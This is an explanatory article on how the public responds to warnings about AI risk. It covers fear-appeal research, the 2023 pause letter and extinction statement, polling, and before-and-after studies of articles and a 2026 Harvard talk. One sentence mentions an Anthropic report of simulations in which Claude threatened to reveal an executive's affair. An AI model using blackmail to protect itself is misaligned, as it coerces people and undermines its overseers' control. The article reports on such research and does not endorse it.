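# How audiences interpret warnings about AI risk and whether they change behaviour

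## How a warning is supposed to change what people do

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements that the technology could do serious harm, usually made in the hope that somebody will prevent it. They range from warnings about fraud, lost jobs and biased decisions to extinction warnings, which claim that AI could kill all or nearly all humans. The speakers include academics, campaigners, the heads of AI companies and insiders, meaning present or former employees of the companies that build advanced AI. A warning's effect depends on what listeners take it to mean, whether they trust the speaker, and whether they see anything they could do about it. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied these questions since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, disease and dangerous driving, and more recently climate change.

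The current run of extinction warnings began in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals incompatible with human survival and that nobody might be able to stop it. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar public warnings that year. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, published *Human Compatible* in 2019, and in 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a chance of about one in ten that AI would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects within a century. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems, left Google so that he could speak freely, and many researchers and company heads signed open statements calling for a pause in development and warning of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published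 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and a resignation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prompted more warnings in September 2026. Other researchers have warned over the same period about harms already under way, and some of them regard the talk of extinction as a distraction.

### The steps from warning to action

Researchers who study flood and storm warnings divide the public's response into stages. People have to hear the warning, understand it, believe it and conclude that it applies to them before they decide what to do and do it. People can't move away from a technology in use everywhere as they can from a flood, so warnings about AI are mostly meant to change laws and company rules. This adds a political stage, and the full sequence becomes hearing the warning, understanding it, believing it, caring about it, supporting a policy, intending to act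 and acting.

In an invented example, a retired teacher watches a television interview in which a former employee of an AI company puts the chance that AI kills everyone at one in five. He urges viewers to write to their member of parliament in favour of compulsory safety tests. She correctly understands that he means future systems, not the chatbot on her phone. She half believes him, and raises her own estimate from almost nothing to one in twenty. She worries for several days. When a polling company rings, she says that she supports compulsory tests, and she intends to write the letter. But she is not sure which bill the man had in mind, or whether her member of parliament has any say in it. A month later she has written nothing, so the poll has recorded her support but her member of parliament has not heard about it.

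Her brother, who watched the same interview, thinks the extinction claim is nonsense. He writes the letter anyway, because he dislikes the companies and wants somebody to inspect them. People can evidently skip a stage, so measuring only one stage can give a misleading picture of the others. It helps to distinguish four outcomes: attention, belief, support for a policy, and action. Attention includes what researchers call salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds, whatever they believe about it. Climate change shows how much these outcomes can differ across a whole population. According to *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, about 72% of people in the United States and 85% worldwide believe that the climate is changing, yet many of them take no action.

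### Threat, fear and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts doubts about such messages from as early as 1953, when the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people made anxious by a message may stop paying attention, play down the danger, or turn on the person who delivered it.

The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain when a warning changes behaviour. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied it to environmental and technological hazards. In the model, listeners first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, they lose interest and the message has no effect.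 If it seems serious, they then judge whether an available action would work and whether they can carry it out (efficacy).

How people respond to a threat they take seriously depends on the second judgement, perceived efficacy. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will use it, which Witte calls danger control. Someone who fears skin cancer but thinks it is too late to prevent it can only manage the fear, and may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that the message is manipulative. She calls this fear control. Greater perceived threat strengthens whichever response people make, and they switch from danger control to fear control at a "critical point" where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. A speaker who keeps emphasising the threat without saying more about the remedy can therefore push an audience that was ready to act into denial.

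Witte's cases include a failure of each kind. In 1988, US authorities urged 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they did not think radon was a serious danger to themselves. Nuclear accidents are the opposite case, because residents greatly dread them but can do little about them. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, another 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted information about prevention and the effects of exposure.

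Extinction warnings resemble the nuclear case, and two details of Witte's model fit them badly. Witte lists angry protest by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear, and she counts a listener's sense of manipulation as a rejection of the message. Both classifications make sense for messages about sunscreen. But where only governments and companies can reduce a hazard, protest may be the most direct form of danger control open to a citizen. And a listener who hears a company describe its own product as dangerous may have good grounds to ask what the company gains. Giving a warning less weight because of who gives it and what they might gain is called source discounting, and it may have nothing to do with fear.

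Evidence on how well the model holds up comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect across attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined was *d* = 0.29. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 puts the average person in the frightened group above about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

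Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without one. So Witte was right that efficacy matters, but the results don't support her stronger claim that a frightening message without a remedy makes things worse. The average effect of messages without an efficacy statement was still positive, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Some single experiments do fit her prediction. In one on bulimia, the message without efficacy information moved people the wrong way (−0.60) and the message with it moved them strongly the right way (1.40), but each figure comes from only 22 people.

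Several of their other results bear on AI:

- Strongly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, from only 21 samples and with a wide margin of error).
- Fear appeals worked better for one-off actions such as a vaccination (0.43) than for actions people must keep repeating (0.21).
- Messages that stressed severity alone had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that stressed both severity and the listener's own susceptibility did.

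A warning of extinction is as severe as a warning can be, but it may not make listeners feel personally in danger or give them anything concrete to do.

Specialists still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective, and some researchers think they work only in rare cases. ORAU's training material, *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, still advises that frightening messages without a remedy can backfire. The advice to include a remedy is sound, but the pooled data do not support predicting that the average health message will backfire.

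### From intention to behaviour

Much of the research on fear appeals does not measure behaviour, because attitudes and intentions are easier to measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. That study found no difference in tetanus vaccine uptake between people who saw a frightening flipchart and those who saw a plain one.

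The intention–behaviour gap is the difference between what people say they will do and what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006) measured it in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, which combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment, strengthened their intentions, and then checked what they did. Intentions rose by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36. Assuming a bell curve as before, the average treated person was above about 75% of the comparison group in intention and about 64% in behaviour. The effect on intention is larger than a typical message would produce, because Webb and Sheeran selected experiments that had changed intentions.

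Later work also finds that intentions change more than behaviour, though the size of the gap varies. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, cite a review of physical-activity experiments in which intention changed by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15, and a review on exercise and diet in which the changes were 0.64 and 0.41. They also report that intentions predict behaviour less well when the goal is difficult, when it competes with other goals, and when people are short of time or resources. Stable intentions are better predictors. In one study the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions held steady and 0.27 among people whose intentions shifted (1 would be perfect prediction). Someone who resolves to campaign for AI regulation after reading an alarming article has a difficult goal, many competing goals, and an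 intention that may change with the next week's news.

### A threat nobody has experienced

It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, 202 concerned health and only 13 concerned the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, barely distinguishable from zero. Most smokers know of somebody who died of lung cancer and somebody who quit, but nobody has lived through the kind of event that AI extinction warnings describe, and no individual can remove the danger by changing a habit.

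That difference makes the result about backfire less reassuring. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages with and without efficacy statements, while Witte's prediction concerns what listeners believe. Witte notes that listeners who receive no efficacy information rely on experience and prior beliefs. A smoker who hears only about tumours already knows that quitting helps. A person who hears that AI may kill everyone has no equivalent knowledge. Any effective response would have to be collective, so they would have to judge whether a law would work, whether enough others would push for it, and whether rival companies and countries would comply. They may respond with denial, although the health experiments cannot establish whether this happens.

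Climate change is a better comparison because no individual can remove the threat. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 treatments or to a passage of literature, and measured four outcomes. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Evoking negative emotions raised willingness to share information on social media the most, by 12.1%. The fourth outcome was tree planting. Participants could work through up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and each completed page funded the planting of a real tree. No treatment increased tree planting, and the three that most improved the other outcomes appeared to reduce it.

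The treatments that reduced tree planting also took longest, which partly explains the result, since people will spend only so much time on a survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for treatment length, five other treatments showed a positive effect, though some of the negative effects remained. Average belief in climate change was also already high, at about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. Most people are less settled in their views about extinction from AI, so a warning might shift belief further. Among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, the negative-emotion treatment lowered support for climate policy, which suggests that trying to frighten sceptics could backfire.

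The treatment that strengthened belief most targeted psychological distance, the sense that an event is far from oneself in time, place, social connection or likelihood. Researchers disagree about whether this distance keeps people from acting. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites reviews that question how distant climate change feels to people and how much that matters, and contrasts them with the 63-country result. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives after a policy failure, with an AI system suggesting continuations. In one experiment, cuts in science funding led to a shortage of specialists, which delayed a medical appointment. In the other, a cyberattack disabled satellites. The risk came to feel closer by nearly the same amount in both. Views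 on policy changed substantially in the satellite experiment and hardly at all in the science funding one, although the policy questions also differed. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a randomised climate experiment, vivid personalised letters stirred emotion without increasing behavioural engagement.

AI warnings probably follow the same general pattern as health warnings, in that a credible remedy helps and effects tend to shrink as the action becomes more demanding. The effect sizes should not be assumed to match. Health research also provides little evidence about the speaker's influence, because most of the studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled did not describe the source in enough detail to test it. They suspected that messages from self-interested groups such as corporations would work less well, which matters here because AI's makers issue many of the warnings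 about it. Warnings about a chatbot's answers are closer to ordinary health advice, since the user can check the answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) builds on Witte's distinction between threat and efficacy to study warnings of this kind.

### How to read the evidence

Studies of AI warnings use a few methods, and much confusion comes from using one method to answer a question that only another can answer.

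| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | Randomly assign people to see different messages and compare their answers | That the message caused the difference | Whether the change lasts, and whether anyone acts on it |
| Before-and-after study | Question the same people before and after a message, often with no comparison group | How far answers moved | Whether the message moved them, or something else did |
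| Opinion poll | Question a sample of the population, once or at intervals | How common a view is, and whether it is spreading | Why people hold it, and how much they care |
| Self-reported behaviour | Ask people what they have done | Actions that leave no public record | Whether people remember correctly and answer honestly |
| Measured behaviour | Record what people do | That the action took place | What caused it, unless the study also assigned people at random |

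The measured effect of a warning depends on what it is compared with. In the satellite experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, personalised writing made the risk feel 0.90 standard deviations closer than unrelated writing did, but only 0.38 closer than an expert-written story on the same subject. A decent story therefore achieves much of the larger effect without personalisation.

The effect of a warning is harder to identify without a comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk in a Harvard audience rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion. The event may well have changed people's views, but people who have just listened to a speaker may also give the answer they think is expected. The audience may also be unlike the general public, since its median estimate was already 50% before the talk.

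Measured behaviour is the best evidence of whether a warning leads people to act, though it still needs interpreting. The tree-planting task measured real effort, but the results also depended on how much time participants had left. Outside the laboratory, the relevant actions are letters, donations, votes, resignations and changes in company policy. Many of these leave records, but researchers can't randomly assign who hears a public warning. They must usually compare behaviour in the weeks before and after it, when other news, such as product launches, layoffs and elections, could also have affected what people did.

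## The 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

The pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came within ten weeks in the spring of 2023. Pollsters asked Americans about the letter and the statement within two weeks of each, so there is a record of what people said as well as what the companies did.

### From the letter to the statement

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and observed by every major developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories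 and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

The pause letter does not use the word "extinction". Its questions concern propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation, so a person could sign it out of worry about any of these. Unlike many fear appeals, it came with a detailed remedy, but one that only laboratories and governments could carry out. Members of the public could add their names, and the total passed 31,000. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI, was an early signatory. The Future of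 Life Institute publicised the signatures of Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that award with Bengio, did not sign. *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reported at the start of May that Hinton had resigned from Google after more than a decade and had not wanted to criticise it or its rivals publicly before he left. When CBS News asked him in March about the chance that AI could wipe out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. By May he was much franker, telling interviewers that machines would become much more intelligent than people and asking how humanity would survive it.

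Hinton's departure weakened two common reasons for doubting a warning. He no longer worked for a company that might profit from talk of powerful AI. He had also long thought that these systems were inferior to the brain and had only recently changed his mind, so it was hard to dismiss his warning as predictable pessimism, something he would say whatever the facts were. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he was 75 and gave his age as one reason for leaving, so his departure was a smaller sacrifice than it might seem.

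Hinton gave his audience little to act on. He told a conference that he wished he had a simple solution but did not. He also said that stopping development might be rational, but that expecting it was naive because companies and countries compete. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports one suggestion, an international agreement on AI weapons modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. In Witte's model, Hinton's warning presents a severe threat with very little efficacy.

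Hinton did sign the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published on 30 May. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, as pandemics and nuclear war are. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading developers among them: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio also signed, as did AI professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) counted more than 350 names and noted that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

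The extinction statement assigns no task and sets no deadline, which probably helps explain why company heads could sign it ten weeks after a letter that asked their own companies to pause training larger models. This lack of commitments also left their motives open to question. On the day the statement was released, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that it was a marketing ploy.

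### How much support a pause had

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The pause was supported by 69% of respondents and opposed by 13%.

After critics said the question led people towards agreement, YouGov ran a survey experiment the following week, showing 1,000 adult citizens one of three wordings at random. Support ranged from 57% to 61% (Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, later gave the range as 58–61%). The think tank then ran its own poll of 2,444 people (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). Its question replaced "more than 1,000" leaders with "some" and added that other technology leaders disagreed. Another 2023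 poll, listed by the research group AI Impacts, asked about a legally binding pause.

| Poll | What the question contained | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | More than 1,000 leaders and their fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same wording | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same wording plus the critics' case | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments or names | 57% | 22% |
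| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | "Some" leaders in favour, others against | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 2023, in AI Impacts | A "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every version of the question, but the level of support varied by 20 points. Wording explains less of this variation than the table suggests. Only the three middle questions went to randomly assigned groups, and support differed by at most four points among them. Each group had about 330 people, which gives each figure a margin of error of roughly five points, so those differences could be chance. Support also fell eight points between YouGov's two polls on an identically worded question. The second poll used a different sample, took place when the letter was no longer fresh news, and asked the question after others about human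 extinction rather than after one about AI overtaking human intelligence.

Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording lowered support to 51%. That may be partly why, but support was still 60% in YouGov's version that included the critics' case. The two organisations also recruited people differently, and Elsey and Moss offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. Elsey and Moss warn that people may give "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot to questions they have never considered. YouGov's second poll contains a likely example, in which 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending, but 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race ought to be concerned about it ending at all, so naming a cause evidently raised the concern people reported.

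### Agreement without much worry

Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults on the extinction statement on 2 and 3 June, within days of its publication. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59% agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

The people polled in June did not seem especially troubled. An estimated 68% worried "only a little bit" or less in daily life about the negative effects of AI, compared with 71% in April. Between the two polls, Hinton resigned and the statement came out, both to heavy news coverage. Rethink Priorities calculated that a random person from the June poll would be more worried than a random person from the April poll 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The comparison gives no sign of a large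 rise in worry, but it has no control group, and the pause letter had already appeared before the April poll.

It is harder to tell what people believe. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, half of respondents said about 15% or more. The most common answer was around 1%, and 13% answered zero, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up to 26%. We might expect people who literally believed in a 15% chance of extinction to be more than a little worried. Perhaps many respondents used the number loosely to mean "possible". Others may have meant it but thought the danger was distant or that they could do nothing about it.

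Agreement with the statement is weak evidence of concern, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing and the sentence mentions no tax, delay or lost product that might deter them. They can also endorse AI risk as a priority without ranking it against anything else. In April, when Elsey and Moss asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. This suggests that few Americans had AI foremost in mind when they thought about extinction, although the question measured likelihood rather than priority.

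Agreement in the 2023 polls is even weaker evidence that people will act. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who agree with the extinction statement may not support particular policies, and that people who reject it may support some of them. Neither poll recorded whether anyone wrote to a politician or gave money. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public directly about extinction will not build the civil movement that safety policies need. The 2023 polls are consistent with that argument but cannot establish it, because they did not measure action or test other messages. Support for a pause did not fade with the news, however. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of Americans favoured one until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

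### Reasons for disagreeing

A follow-up survey asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers about the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the comments of the 342 who disagreed. Researchers sorted the comments into themes, and one comment could count towards several.

The most common objection, raised in 36% of these comments, was that other problems mattered more. Many people named pandemics and nuclear war, which the statement had compared with AI, and many others named climate change, which it had not mentioned. Some may have been objecting to the comparison rather than to reducing the risk. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Younger people raised other priorities more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%), but the researchers had not planned this comparison and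 advise checking it in a larger sample.

Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them still wanted controls on its use. A further 21.6% thought AI was not a threat yet. One person could not get Siri to take dictation reliably, and another remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Many seemed to think AI did not need to be a priority now if it could not cause extinction now. They may have assumed there would be time to respond later, but few said so.

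Smaller groups thought people would keep AI under control (8.8%), pointed to its benefits (8.8%), or thought it could not cause such harm because it lacked intelligence, feelings or independence (5%). Only 2.9% dismissed the danger as science fiction. None of the reported themes was distrust of the signatories, possibly because the question was about the statement rather than the people who signed it.

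Rethink Priorities' press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* says that 23% of "respondents" rejected the danger of extinction, but that is 23% of those who disagreed with the statement. As a share of everyone surveyed, the figure is about 7%. Neither figure measures how many Americans disbelieve in the danger, because people who disbelieve in it could give another reason for disagreeing, or agree with the statement because even a remote possibility deserves attention.

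The stated reasons may also be rationalisations. People often form an impression quickly and look for a justification when asked. Suppose a man rejects the statement because nobody he knows worries about AI, but when asked why, he mentions climate change, a respectable reason that he may sincerely believe. A campaigner who persuades him that governments can deal with both problems still hasn't addressed why he rejected the statement. Rethink Priorities adds that a person may have several sufficient reasons, so that answering one changes nothing. It proposes experiments that vary the message, for example by dropping the comparison with other dangers, to test whether agreement changes.

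### Students at two Chinese universities

A year later, in April 2024, Corvino and Li put similar questions to 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities (*Survey*, 2024). Only 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. Asked whether AI could threaten human existence, 17% agreed and 64% disagreed. Most (80%) expected AI to do more good than harm.

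Yet 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, the strongest result in the survey. An audience can evidently support regulation without accepting an extinction warning or the specific remedy proposed with it. Corvino and Li cite an earlier Chinese survey by a Beijing research centre that showed the same pattern. In that survey, 27.4% of participants supported pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 91% supported compulsory ethics and safety rules for large models that provide services to the public.

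The comparison with the United States is rough. Elite students are not typical of China, the pause letter was a year old, and the question covered large AI systems generally, not just those more powerful than GPT-4. The survey was anonymous, but students had to supply an account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat to be paid, and some may have given the answers they thought the authorities preferred. This is a greater concern for the question about regulation, where the majority's answer matched government policy, than for those about extinction and the pause, which Corvino and Li regarded as largely apolitical.

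### What the companies did

The leading laboratories did not pause. Two days after the letter made the news, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). Six months after the letter, Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) found that OpenAI was still developing new models and that Meta and Amazon were moving more resources into AI. In September, Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the extinction statement in May, but signing did not commit him to turning down such an investment. According to Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, both companies and consumers adopted AI faster after the letter than before it.

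Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which executives could not stop alone. If he was right, convincing the head of one company that the warning was true would not have been enough to bring about a pause.

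The organisers claimed more success with governments. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to a stronger draft AI law in the European Union, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the campaigners had failed to get a pause but had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI. Both accounts infer the letter's influence mainly from what happened after it. Politicians were also reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and would probably have held some of these meetings without the letter.

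Hinton's influence is easier to trace because officials contacted him directly. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* describes a call in early May from Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, and a conversation with the US senator Bernie Sanders. The British government invited him to Downing Street, where he spoke to a dozen of the prime minister's advisers. According to the magazine, he told them that AI would eliminate so many jobs that they should consider a universal basic income.

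## What one article or one talk does to people's beliefs

Several researchers have tried to measure the effect of a single article, video or talk by questioning people just before and just after it. The 2023 polls could not isolate that effect, because they recorded what Americans thought while the pause letter and the extinction statement were in the news. In the before-and-after studies, members of the public tend to be somewhat more worried afterwards on average, although many give the same answer both times.

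### Warnings compared with neutral articles

The experiment with the best comparison groups, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues at New York University, 2026), tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. The researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit Americans with no training in computer science, and randomly assigned them to read one of five packets of seven or eight pages. Four packets explained either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what people see on services such as Netflix), with or without human-like wording, and took no side on whether AI is good or bad. For example, the human-like version said that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version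 referred to the mechanisms behind them.

Hou and colleagues' fifth packet, "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three published warnings: a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, Metz's article about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its Claude model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Of 900 people, 815 passed a reading test, 97 of whom had read the warnings.

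Human-like wording made little difference. When results for the two technologies were combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that wording had no meaningful effect. The other, on whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. The explicit warnings changed some answers but not others.

| Question | Change after the warnings | Change in the four neutral groups | Before-and-after evidence among people who read the warnings |
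|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI good for society? | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 | Very strong evidence of change |
| Can testing make AI safe? | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 | Very strong evidence of change |
| Might humans lose control of AI? | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 | Inconclusive |
| Will AI replace human experts? | +0.09 | −0.03 to +0.04 | Inconclusive |
| Will AI replace people? (six questions combined) | 0.00 | −0.01 to +0.02 | Favours no change |
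| How responsible is the user for harm? | +0.02 | −0.11 to +0.02 | Favours no change |
| How responsible is the developer? | +0.05 | +0.01 to +0.05 | Favours no change |
| How responsible is the AI system? | −0.07 | −0.03 to +0.07 | Inconclusive |

The first three rows use five-point scales. For the questions about replacement, 0.09 means nine percentage points. Responsibility is a rank from 1 (most responsible) to 3. Hou and colleagues judged the evidence with Bayes factors, which here measure how many times more probable the data are if the packet changed people's views than if it did not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

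In the study by Hou and colleagues, people who read the warnings ended up about 0.2 points more worried about losing control of AI than people who read neutral packets on language models. The published analysis calls the result on loss of control inconclusive because it compares the group that read the warnings only with its own earlier answers. Those answers were to different questions, because the researchers wanted to avoid repetition. The questions before the reading included whether people might rely too much on AI, and those afterwards included whether people might become unable to turn it off. The second set is harder to agree with, so agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among people who had read the warnings. The questions about safety testing also changed, and there the neutral groups' confidence rose. The warnings therefore probably lowered confidence in testing by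 about half a point, which is more than the before-and-after figure shows.

Hou and colleagues measured a change in general opinion of AI. They did not ask about the chance of extinction or support for any law. The setting also favoured the warnings, because participants received $16.50 and knew they would face questions on the text, whereas most people who come across such an article can stop at the headline. The reading test excluded 38 of 200 people from one of the language-model groups and 3 of 100 from the group that read the warnings, which may have made the groups slightly less comparable.

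Articles can also move opinion in AI's favour. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) reported in *Science Communication* that, in an experiment, whether an article stressed AI's benefits or its risks affected Americans' support for developing it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment within a nationally representative survey, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, had no effect. Comparing a hopeful text with a gloomy one shows how far apart their readers end up, but not which text changed people's views. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic and reduced their support for regulation.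 Outside an experiment, people who read a warning are likely to see positive messages too.

### The Harvard book talk

A live event gives the speaker more time and lets the audience argue back. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead with AI largely unimpeded. They reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

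The rise in the median estimate from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from one range (40–60%) to the next (60–80%). The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose two surveys Kestin and Soares could match, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. People who had heard less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more.

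| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares began, 93% already agreed with the wording of the extinction statement, compared with 59% in Rethink Priorities' poll of American adults. Afterward, 96% agreed, and strong agreement had risen from 73% to 85%. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. The 40 people whose first survey had no matching second survey may include some who were unimpressed and left.

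The study also lacked a comparison group. Kestin and Soares calculate that the changes are 3,734 times more probable if the event tended to raise estimates than if rises and falls were equally likely. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation, but social pressure to agree with the speaker is still possible, because anonymous polling reduces it without removing it. Polling a second audience before and after a sceptic's talk would have shown whether people simply move towards the speaker's view.

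### Why newcomers move and experts often do not

The simplest explanation for the Harvard pattern is that more of the talk was new to newcomers. Someone who has already weighed an argument has no reason to count it again, so an expert whose estimate doesn't change may be reasoning well. Higher starting estimates do not explain the pattern, because familiarity did not correlate significantly with people's estimates before the talk. However, the measurement may be flawed, because Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard several surprising arguments might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would link low familiarity with a change of mind even if prior knowledge made no difference. Also, only two of the ten self-described experts changed their estimates at all, so the apparent fall among experts could easily be chance.

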